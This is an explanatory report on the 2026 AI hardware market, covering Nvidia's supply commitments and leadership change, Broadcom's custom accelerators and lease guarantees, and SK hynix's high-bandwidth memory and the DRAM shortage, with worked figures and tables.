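Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing what it sold in the latest quarter. At that rate, its $390 billion in supply commitments would cover more than three years of production. But Nvidia forecasts growth of 75%, which would bring revenue to roughly $740 billion in fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 71.5%, those products would cost about $210 billion to produce, so the commitments would cover less than two years. The supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala, so Nvidia doesn't have to take all the parts at once.

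If demand fell, Nvidia could cancel or postpone some orders, but for the rest it would have to accept parts it couldn't use or pay a penalty. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss as soon as it expects that it can't sell what it has bought or promised to buy. A loss of a tenth of the $390 billion would be $39 billion, half of Nvidia's operating profit in the latest quarter. Sales and prices would probably be falling at the same time. Waiting for demand to return might not help, because a new generation of chips appears every year and parts quickly become outdated.

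### Sales to China

Nvidia has already had such a loss on a smaller scale. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, most recently the H20. In the fiscal year ending in January 2025, China including Hong Kong still provided $17 billion of revenue, or 13% of the total. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia then recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips in stock and parts on order, which cut its gross margin for the quarter to about 61%, from the 71% it would otherwise have reported.

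The US government later agreed to license the H20, but sales did not recover. They came to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because large Chinese orders never arrived, according to VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call. The Chinese authorities had been pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

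A year later, Nvidia's $130 billion forecast still excludes revenue in China from data center compute, the processors and systems that do AI calculations. Nvidia can still sell other products there, such as gaming chips. Investors are not counting on Chinese AI sales, and any that Nvidia makes would come on top of the forecast. The longer-term risk is that Chinese developers will write their software for domestic chips and no longer need CUDA, even if both governments allow trade again.

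### Investments in customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its products. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's systems. Two months earlier, Nvidia had promised to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under a $6.3 billion order. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and has bought a stake in Intel.

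Critics call this circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on Nvidia's racks. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in the developer, but no outside money has come in. If the developer finds paying users, the investment pays off as any other would, and Nvidia profits from both the racks and the stake. If the developer fails, Nvidia loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time.

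Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in August that Nvidia held $101 billion of equity in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Nvidia may have paid less than that in cash, because the shares may have risen in value. Adding supply commitments, leases and guarantees for customers' power supplies brought the total to $581 billion. Customers were also taking longer to pay, and owed Nvidia $63 billion, equal to 60 days of sales, up from 45. This can mean that customers are short of cash, or that many racks shipped late in the quarter. In November Shilov put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the $390 billion for suppliers leaves about $150 billion for customers.

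Nvidia answered its critics in August with its first forecast for a full year ahead. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the predicted growth of 70% far exceeded the 44% that analysts expected. Strong orders alone can't settle the argument, because circular financing would also produce them. The hyperscalers' $60.1 billion is better evidence, since these companies have large profits and don't need Nvidia's money. The doubts apply mainly to the remaining 44% of data center revenue, and Nvidia doesn't publish how much of that comes from companies it has invested in.

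### The change of chief executive

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026. Nvidia announced that Kress would serve as interim chief executive and remain chief financial officer while the board looked inside and outside the company for a permanent successor. The board also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip software company Synopsys. Xinhua also reported Huang's departure and Kress's interim role in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

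Jones told investors on 17 November that Huang had resigned after disclosures of conduct inconsistent with the company's code, according to Kerravala. The board's investigation was continuing, and Jones ruled out Huang's return as chief executive. The investigation had already affected some business before the resignation. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) cites Nvidia resellers who described a few uneasy customers and at least one that had put a purchase on hold. That is a small sample, and Kress said customers and suppliers fully supported the company.

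Nvidia's October quarter ended 18 days before Huang resigned, so its results can't show how the company will do without him. Nvidia's products for the next two years are largely settled, with Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. A new chief executive will have more influence over later products and over how much more Nvidia commits to suppliers and invests in customers.

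The SEC has opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express that cites The New York Times. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) notes that Reuters could not establish which accounting issues the SEC was examining and that many such inquiries end without action. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in late trading after the results on 17 November, but fell 14% on 20 November, the day of the Reuters report.

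## Broadcom and custom accelerators

Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs. Unlike Nvidia, it makes accelerators for only a few very large companies. It had six AI customers in September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*.

### How Google and Broadcom make a TPU

Google began using TPUs in its data centers in 2015, at first only for inference. Later versions can also train models. Google runs its own services on them and rents them out through its cloud business. Ironwood, the seventh generation, can link up to 9,216 chips into one system.

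Google's engineers decide what a new TPU should calculate, how much data it should hold and how it should connect to neighboring chips. They describe the logic in a specialized programming language. They also write the compiler, the software that translates an AI model into instructions for the chip. Broadcom's engineers turn the logic into a physical layout, which fixes the position of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The layout has to let signals arrive on time and keep every part of the chip from getting too hot. Some mistakes show up only when the first test chips come back from the foundry, and correcting them can take months.

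Broadcom also contributes its own circuits, most importantly the high-speed links, which few companies can design well. Data moves inside a chip on thousands of parallel wires, but the chip's edge has room for far fewer connections. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) therefore packs the data into a few very fast streams, and another unpacks them at the other end. At 200 billion bits per second, a signal blurs within a short length of copper, and the receiving circuit has to reconstruct it.

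Broadcom designs the package, orders wafers and packaging from TSMC, and tests the finished chips. It doesn't supply the memory, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, a report on the company's September earnings call.

The contracts are not public, but in such partnerships the customer usually owns the logic it designed, and the supplier keeps the rights to its own circuits. Google could take its design to another company, which would have to produce a new layout with different links. Broadcom can't sell TPUs to whomever it likes. A customer with a small chip team can leave more of the design to Broadcom.

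### A grid of multipliers

The main part of a TPU is a grid of simple circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The first TPU's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 multipliers. Newer versions have several grids.

A grid of two rows and two columns can compute the two weighted sums from the GPU example, with the inputs 2 and 3. Each column holds the weights for one output:

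| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (input 2) | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Row 2 (input 3) | 8 + 1 × 3 = 11 | 0 + 5 × 3 = 15 |

The inputs move from left to right and the running totals move down. The 8 from the top of column 1 passes to the multiplier below, which adds 3, so 11 comes out at the bottom. Column 2 produces 15 in the same way. The next inputs follow immediately, so all the multipliers can stay in use. Engineers call this a systolic array because data moves through it in regular beats, like blood pumped by the heart.

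In a grid of multipliers with 256 columns, the chip fetches an input once and uses it 256 times. The running totals go straight to the next multiplier instead of back to memory. This saves a lot of energy, because moving a number across a chip can take more energy than multiplying it. Nvidia's tensor cores also multiply blocks of numbers, but a GPU devotes more of its area to general-purpose units and the circuits that schedule their work.

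The grid is efficient only when it is full. A layer with 300 outputs needs two passes through a grid with 256 columns, and the second pass fills only 44 of them, so on average 41% of the grid is idle. The grid is even less suited to calculations that read from scattered memory locations or whose next step depends on the last result. TPUs have other units for such work, but those are much less powerful.

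A TPU can still train and run many kinds of neural networks. The larger risk comes from the time it takes to develop a chip. Engineers may settle the design two years before the chip enters a data center, and its owner needs several years of use to recover the cost. If researchers find a better type of model in the meantime, GPU owners can write new routines for it, while owners of a narrowly designed chip may be stuck with hardware that runs it slowly.

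### When a custom chip pays off

Suppose a company pays $500 million to design an accelerator, and each finished chip costs $5,000 less than a GPU that does the same work. The company breaks even at 100,000 chips ($500 million ÷ $5,000).

| Chips bought | Design cost per chip | Gain or loss compared with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | –$450 million |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 500,000 | $1,000 | +$2 billion |
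| 1,000,000 | $500 | +$4.5 billion |

A buyer of 10,000 chips would do far better with GPUs, because Nvidia spreads its design costs over all its customers. Each generation of a custom chip needs a new design, so the company has to reach 100,000 chips again every year or two. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts. Only the hyperscalers and the largest AI labs repeatedly build on that scale. For them, one gigawatt would power about 670,000 of these chips and save $2.8 billion after the design cost.

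The saving also depends on the price of GPUs. If Nvidia cut its price by $3,000 per GPU, the custom chip would save only $2,000 per chip and break even at 250,000 chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it could afford such a cut. But a company that also buys 500,000 GPUs would then pay $1.5 billion less for them, three times what it spent on its own design. A custom chip can therefore be worth designing partly to negotiate lower GPU prices.

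Part of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit, although Broadcom's profit is high too. In the quarter to May 2026, Broadcom's chip division had revenue of $15.0 billion and direct costs of $4.6 billion, a gross margin of about 70% before some costs such as stock-based pay. That margin also covers network and other chips, and Broadcom doesn't publish one for accelerators alone. A buyer that gets its memory elsewhere pays Broadcom no markup on it.

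Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said in September that Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom accelerator, can run the most advanced models at half the cost of a GPU. CRN also quotes him as saying that the newest TPU performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Both claims come from a seller, and the one about Jalapeno refers to OpenAI's own workloads, which OpenAI and Broadcom designed the chip to run.

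### Ethernet switches and VMware

Accelerators brought in 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to August, and network products brought in the rest. The best-known of these network products are the Tomahawk chips for Ethernet switches. Ethernet is the standard technology for connecting computers in offices and data centers, and a switch reads the address on each small packet of data and sends it out through the right connection.

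The number of connections on a switch chip limits how many accelerators a network with a given number of layers can join. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can provide 512 connections of 200 billion bits per second each. In a network with two layers of switches, each lower switch uses 256 connections for accelerators and the other 256 for upper switches. Each upper switch can reach 512 lower ones, so the network can join 512 × 256 = 131,072 accelerators. With 64 connections per switch, two layers could join no more than 2,048. A larger network would need a third layer, which adds cables, lasers and delay.

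Customers use these switches with GPUs as well as custom chips. Broadcom now wants Ethernet to replace links such as Nvidia's NVLink between the accelerators in a rack. These links need especially short delays, and Broadcom designed another chip, Tomahawk Ultra, for them. CRN reports that customers began installing it in the quarter to August and that Broadcom expects them to use it to connect accelerators within racks in fiscal 2027. Tan expects network revenue to grow as fast as accelerator revenue over the next few years, although so far it has grown more slowly.

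Broadcom also has a large software business, which it expanded in November 2023 by buying VMware for about $69 billion. VMware's software divides one physical server into several virtual ones, so a bank, for example, can run many separate programs on one machine and move them to another if the first fails. Broadcom has moved customers from one-time licenses to subscriptions and sells many of VMware's products as a bundle called VMware Cloud Foundation. Some customers have complained of much higher bills.

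Software costs little to copy, and Broadcom's software division had a gross margin of 93% in the quarter to May, again before some costs. It brought in 32% of the two divisions' combined revenue and 38% of their combined operating profit. The division makes Broadcom less dependent on AI than its accelerator business suggests. Broadcom is also offering VMware's customers a platform for running AI in their own data centers, but software remains a small part of its AI plans.

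### The quarter to August 2026

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, up 86% from a year earlier. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion, or 56% of the total. The table also includes the company's forecast for the quarter ending 1 November. Broadcom had not published results for that quarter by early December.

| | Quarter to August 2025 | Quarter to May 2026 | Quarter to August 2026 | Forecast, quarter to November 2026 |
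|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | about $5.2 billion | $10.8 billion | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Other chips | about $4.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Software | $6.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Total revenue | $16.0 billion | $22.2 billion | $29.6 billion | $34.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.1% | – |
| Net income | $4.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $13.1 billion | – |

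AI chips accounted for $11.5 billion of the $13.6 billion increase in revenue over the year, while sales of other chips barely changed. Software revenue rose 29%, after rising 9% in the previous quarter. That jump may overstate demand, because Broadcom records some license revenue as soon as a contract starts, and the amount depends on whether the customer can cancel.

Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to be $58 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 1 November 2026, $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. In June the forecast for fiscal 2026 was $56 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Nvidia's growth forecast implies revenue of about $740 billion in the year to January 2028, over six times the AI revenue Broadcom expects in roughly the same period.

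Some analysts on the September call thought Tan's forecast was cautious. He replied that Broadcom could ship significantly more, but that customers might not have buildings ready for the chips or enough memory to go with them.

### Orders and plans

Customers and suppliers often announce AI projects in gigawatts of electrical power. It is hard to infer the price from a gigawatt figure, which can refer to a signed contract or only to capacity the companies hope to have in 2028.

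In April 2026, Broadcom signed an agreement to develop and supply Google's future TPUs and other parts for its AI racks through 2031, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026). It also agreed to give Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing capacity, starting in 2027. The companies did not publish a price for either agreement. By September, Tan planned to deliver 5 gigawatts to Anthropic in 2027 alone.

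| Customer | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs and other rack parts through 2031, worth tens of billions of dollars a year | Signed agreement; the yearly amount is Tan's estimate |
| Anthropic | 1 gigawatt of Ironwood TPUs in 2026 | Firm, with deliveries under way |
| Anthropic | 5 gigawatts of newer TPUs in 2027 | Signed agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts, the rest a plan |
| Anthropic | Up to 10 more gigawatts in 2028 | Plan |
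| OpenAI | 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno in 2027 | First chips shipped; the amount is a plan |
| OpenAI | More than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeno and its successor | Plan |
| Meta | 3 gigawatts | Order received for 1 gigawatt, the rest a plan |
| Two unnamed customers | $6 billion | Orders received |

The entries for Meta and the two unnamed customers come from the June call on MarketBeat. OpenAI and Broadcom had announced a larger goal of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 in October 2025. Apple has also extended its custom-chip agreements with Broadcom to 2031, according to Boardroom Alpha, but the deal may not involve AI accelerators, since Apple buys many kinds of chips.

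Broadcom's accounts give a better measure of firm orders. In May 2026 its customers had committed to $164.6 billion of future purchases, and Broadcom expected to record about 30% of that as revenue within 12 months. The total includes software and a long-term contract for custom accelerators, signed between February and May with a customer Broadcom does not name. Even if the entire amount were for AI chips, it would cover less than half of the $345 billion that Tan forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028. The real share could be higher, because the total leaves out contracts of a year or less, contracts that customers may cancel and everything signed since May.

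By May, Broadcom had committed to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it in fiscal 2027 and 2028. That equals 37% of its forecast AI revenue for those years. The direct costs of its chip division were about 30% of revenue in the quarter to May, so Broadcom seems to have committed to most of the supply its forecast requires. If customers postponed their plans, it would still have to pay its suppliers.

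### Guarantees for Anthropic's leases

Anthropic is leasing much of its new hardware. In June, Broadcom (2026) set up a financing program with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. The first transaction, worth $35 billion, pays for just over one gigawatt. Investors buy racks containing Broadcom's accelerators and lease them to Anthropic for five years.

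Broadcom guarantees the lease payments, up to $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or sell the racks to reduce its loss. Campbell and Pau call the arrangement risky in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*. Broadcom can record revenue when it delivers the chips, but it still bears part of the risk that its customer won't pay for them.

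In October, four financial firms announced a larger deal, worth $63 billion, to buy Broadcom's accelerators and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Equibles, a website that summarizes company filings, puts Broadcom's maximum liability in this deal at about $43 billion.

The two maximum liabilities total $72 billion, just over five times the $13.7 billion of free cash flow that Broadcom generated in the quarter to August. They may not peak at the same time, and the June liability shrinks as Anthropic pays. But Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI computing fell, and the racks would then also sell for less. Google, which already runs its software on TPUs, would be an obvious buyer for them.

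Tan said the October transaction proved that investors are willing to finance AI on this scale. Because Broadcom shares the risk, the transaction is weaker evidence of what investors would lend to Anthropic alone.

### Few customers and thinner margins

Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to May, up from 40% a year earlier. Its AI business is more concentrated. On the September call, Tan said the forecast for the next two years was based on customer plans for about 30 gigawatts. Anthropic's plans for 2027 and 2028 make up half of that.

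Tan responds that Anthropic and OpenAI are becoming hyperscalers themselves, with their own data centers and customers. They may well be, but Anthropic still relies on outside investors and Broadcom's guarantee to pay for its chips. A hyperscaler such as Google has profits from other businesses to fall back on if AI disappoints.

Critics also point to Broadcom's margins. Accelerators earn less per dollar of revenue than its software and many of its other chips, and complete racks would lower the margin further, as they can at Nvidia. Gross margin, excluding share-based pay and certain costs of past acquisitions, fell from 78.4% to 75.0% in the year to August. In June Broadcom said it would supply only chips, not whole AI systems, according to Value The Markets, a website for private investors. Not selling whole systems would remove the least profitable part of the business.

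In September, Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and asked them to look at operating margin, which also subtracts the costs of research, sales and administration. On the same basis, these costs rose only from $2.04 billion to $2.10 billion in a year when revenue nearly doubled, and operating margin rose from 65.5% to 67.9%.

Tan's argument holds for the past year, but it will weaken. Research, sales and administration now take up only 7% of revenue, down from 13%, so Broadcom has little left to cut. The company forecasts an operating margin of 66% for the quarter to November. Operating profit would still rise from $20.1 billion to about $23.0 billion, but Broadcom would keep only 55 cents of each additional dollar of revenue.

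### In-house design and rival suppliers

A customer that has designed several accelerators with Broadcom may decide to do more of the work itself. Google already designs the logic of its TPUs, and it could hire layout engineers, license high-speed links and order chips directly from TSMC. The Information has reported that Anthropic is in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip. Such a chip could eventually replace some of the TPUs that Anthropic gets through Broadcom, though it isn't clear from the talks who would design it.

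Customers can also switch to another supplier, such as Marvell, which is Amazon's partner and also makes network chips, or MediaTek, which is best known for phone processors. The Information reported in March 2025 that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek on a future TPU, partly because MediaTek charged less per chip than Broadcom. Google can split its orders between suppliers and use each one's offer to bargain with the other.

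Nvidia invested $2 billion in Broadcom's rival Marvell in March 2026. It also works with MediaTek, another rival, on NVLink Fusion, which offers an alternative to Broadcom's Ethernet switches for connecting custom chips.

Tan replies that Broadcom has always been the fastest at taking a TPU from definition to production. If the buyer in the invented example planned to install 200,000 chips per quarter, a three-month delay would cost it $1 billion in lost savings, twice the cost of the design. So a cheaper supplier would have to be almost as fast to be worth switching to.

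Broadcom's agreement with Google through 2031 makes a sudden break unlikely, but nothing published shows that it is exclusive or sets a minimum number of chips. Google could honor it and still give a growing share of the work to MediaTek or its own engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI probably depend on Broadcom more than Google does, because they have less experience designing chips and are in more of a hurry. Of Broadcom's customers, they also have the least reliable plans.

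## SK hynix and high-bandwidth memory

SK hynix makes HBM for Nvidia's GPUs and other accelerators. It also makes ordinary DRAM and NAND flash, the memory that solid-state drives use to keep data when the power is off. HBM made SK hynix important to AI, but the company earned far more from ordinary DRAM in 2026.

### How HBM is made

HBM starts as DRAM dies on a wafer. The factory etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the silicon is thinner than a human hair and the copper reaches both sides. Engineers call these vertical connections through-silicon vias, or TSVs.

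Other machines cut out the dies and stack them so that the copper columns line up. Tiny bumps of solder join each die to the next. The base die, a chip at the bottom of the stack, passes data between the DRAM and the accelerator. A stack of 12 DRAM dies and a base die is less than a millimeter high. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, while SK hynix orders them from TSMC. Finally, a packaging line places the finished stack beside the accelerator.

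Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily, and a small misalignment can break a connection. Heat is also a problem because it has to escape through the whole stack, and DRAM loses data faster when it is hot. SK hynix is discussing a cooler-running design, iHBM, with its suppliers, according to *SK하이닉스, 발열 잡는 'iHBM' 공급망 협의 착수…HBM 선두 수성 승부수* (권, 2026).

One faulty layer can ruin a stack, including its good dies. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, a stack of 12 has an 89% chance (0.99¹²). The share of products that work is called the yield.

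| Chance that each layer works | Yield with 8 layers | Yield with 12 layers | Yield with 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Manufacturers test dies before stacking them and build in spare connections, but they can't replace a die in the middle of a finished stack. SK hynix said in October that its HBM4 yield was above plan and that it had raised its target, but it did not publish the figure.

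### The bandwidth of one stack

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, follows a standard that the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025. Each stack has 2,048 data connections, and each connection carries 8 gigabits per second. A byte has 8 bits, so:

2,048 × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 TB per second

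According to TechPowerUp, an earlier HBM standard had 1,024 connections and reached 256 GB per second. HBM4 has twice as many connections and runs each one four times as fast.

The standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, with 24 or 32 gigabits per die. The largest stack therefore holds 64 GB. Adding dies increases a stack's capacity but not its bandwidth, because the number of connections at the bottom stays the same.

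Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a published bandwidth of 22 TB per second. Each stack must therefore deliver 2.75 TB per second, which requires about 10.7 gigabits per second on every connection. That is a third more than the HBM4 standard specifies, so a memory maker can meet the standard and still fail to qualify as a supplier for Rubin.

### Why memory limits inference

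A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each new token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory. Eight memory stacks at the standard speed provide a bandwidth of 16 TB per second. If the weights take up 100 GB, reading them once takes 100 ÷ 16,000 = 0.00625 seconds, so a single user can get at most 160 tokens per second.

A faster processor would not help. If each weight takes one byte, the model has 100 billion weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per token. At 160 tokens per second, that is 32 trillion calculations per second. A 10-petaflop accelerator would use about 0.3% of its computing power.

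With many users, the accelerator reads the weights once for all of them. But it also stores data about each conversation, called the KV cache, and users can't share most of that. Suppose each conversation takes up 1 GB, which the accelerator has to read for every token:

| Users | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
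| 1 | 101 GB | 158 | 158 |
| 10 | 110 GB | 145 | 1,455 |
| 50 | 150 GB | 107 | 5,333 |
| 100 | 200 GB | 80 | 8,000 |
| 150 | 250 GB | 64 | 9,600 |

With 100 users, the accelerator produces about 50 times as many tokens as with one, while each user waits twice as long for an answer. Each additional user then adds less to the total, which cannot exceed 16,000 tokens per second because each token requires reading 1 GB of conversation data from the KV cache. An accelerator with 250 GB of memory would also be full at 150 users. Long documents and AI agents that work for hours make the KV cache larger, which increases the need for both bandwidth and capacity.

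Developers have found ways around the limit of 160 tokens. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Both methods produce more tokens from the same memory, but a model that uses them still runs faster with more bandwidth.

### From near-failure to Nvidia's main supplier

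SK hynix dates from 1983, according to Renaissance Capital (2026), and began as the electronics company of the Hyundai group. In 1999 it took over the chip business of its rival LG, which left it with heavy debts shortly before memory prices collapsed in 2001. Its creditors kept it in business with new loans and exchanged some of its debt for shares. In April 2002 they supported a sale of its memory business to Micron, but the board of Hynix, as the company was then called, rejected the deal. The SK group's telecom company became its main shareholder in 2012.

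SK hynix developed the first HBM with AMD, which used it in a graphics card in 2015. The market stayed small, and Samsung led it for several years. In 2022 SK hynix began mass production of HBM3 for Nvidia's H100, the GPU that AI companies rushed to buy after ChatGPT launched later that year. SK hynix had spent a decade on the technology, but its timing was also lucky. In early 2025 it overtook Samsung in total DRAM revenue for the first time, as Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share in Q2 This Year* reported.

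### Samsung catches up in HBM

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the following shares of HBM revenue:

| | April–June 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may have taken the lead since then. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the quarter to September and SK hynix $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based its estimates on Korean export statistics for the regions where the two companies have their plants.

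Bernstein's figures don't fit Counterpoint's. Bernstein puts growth from the previous quarter at 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix, which implies sales in that previous quarter of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint had SK hynix selling one and a half times as much as Samsung. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares still leaves SK hynix about 25% ahead. Samsung said that its HBM share had apparently reached the level of its DRAM share, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*. That would be about 38%, which could be first or second place.

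Both sets of figures show Samsung gaining quickly, and SK hynix's difficulties with HBM4 help explain why. The research firm TrendForce reported in June that problems with the memory's data signals had delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK hynix expects to sell more HBM4 than the older HBM3E in the last quarter of 2026. At Samsung, HBM4 already made up about 60% of HBM revenue in the quarter to September. Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

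### The quarter to September 2026

The trouble with HBM4 hardly shows in SK hynix's results. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for July to September 2026. Brokerages had expected an operating profit of 77 trillion won, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

| July–September | Revenue, trillion won | Operating profit, trillion won | Operating margin |
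|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 15% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | –1.8 | –20% |
| 2024 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 2025 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 2026 | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |

The operating margin of 80% is higher than even Nvidia's gross margin. Net profit was much lower than operating profit, at 39.8 trillion won. It includes taxes and investment results, including those from SK hynix's large investment in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia. In the previous quarter, net profit was 93.9 trillion won, well above the operating profit of 60.5 trillion won that SK hynix (2026) reported in July. Operating profit is therefore a better guide to how the memory business is doing.

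TrendForce put SK hynix's DRAM revenue for the latest quarter at $55.3 billion. Bernstein's estimate of $7.6 billion for high-bandwidth memory would make up only about 14% of that.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. In 2024 Micron said that its HBM needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, because the dies are larger and more of them are lost during production. If a factory processes 100 wafers a day, each yielding one unit of ordinary DRAM, and switches 30 of them to HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM. Its total output falls by 20%, and PC and phone makers have 30% less memory to buy from it.

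AI data centers also need more ordinary DRAM. AI agents run programs, search files and call other software, tasks that run on CPUs. Counterpoint says cloud operators used to install one CPU for every four GPUs and now install one for every two. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack can hold 54 TB of ordinary DRAM for its 36 CPUs, compared with 20.7 TB of HBM.

Global DRAM revenue in the quarter to September was almost $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), which reports Counterpoint's figures. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 16 GB of memory in a laptop costs its manufacturer more than $240.

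Counterpoint found that revenue from DDR, the ordinary DRAM used in PCs and most servers, rose 500% in a year, while HBM revenue nearly doubled. HBM prices react slowly to a shortage because buyers and sellers usually negotiate them a year ahead. By the second quarter, HBM sold for about the same price per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, although it was roughly three times as expensive to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026).

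This is why SK hynix's problems with HBM4 did so little harm. TrendForce says the company moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM. Its DRAM revenue then rose 43% in one quarter, the fastest growth among the three large makers, as Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) also notes. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that even CXMT, a Chinese company that sells mainly ordinary DRAM, had a gross margin of 89.5%. This suggests that most of the industry's extraordinary profit in 2026 came from the shortage rather than superior technology.

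A company could stop making HBM if ordinary DRAM is more profitable, but it would risk losing Nvidia and other large customers. TechInsights also expects the price premium for HBM to grow through the rest of the decade. HBM prices for 2027 are already settled, and Samsung describes them as in line with its target.

Some of SK hynix's customers want to replace stacks of 12 dies with stacks of 8, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). A manufacturer can use 24 dies to build three 8-die stacks instead of two 12-die stacks, which gives 50% more total bandwidth. SK hynix interprets the request as an effort to equip more accelerators with the little memory customers can get. Newer dies also hold more data, so eight 32-gigabit dies hold 32 GB, only slightly less than the 36 GB of twelve 24-gigabit dies. But the change also shows that customers can manage with fewer dies per stack when memory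 is scarce and expensive.

### Contracts and the fear of a glut

Memory makers have been through many booms, and each has ended in a glut. DRAM from different companies is largely interchangeable, so buyers choose by price. When prices are high, every manufacturer builds factories, which take years to finish and then start producing at about the same time. Most of a factory's costs are fixed, so its owner keeps producing even when prices are low.

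SK hynix had record sales in the second quarter of 2022. Park reported in *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix Q3 Operating Profit Down 60%* that one quarter later its operating profit was 61% lower and it planned to cut investment by more than half. A year after that it was losing money. HBM helped it return to record profits by the third quarter of 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*.

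A fall in prices would now start from a much higher level. If SK hynix's prices halved while its shipments and costs stayed the same, quarterly revenue would drop to 52.3 trillion won. Operating profit would fall by 63% to 31.0 trillion won, still almost three times what it was a year earlier.

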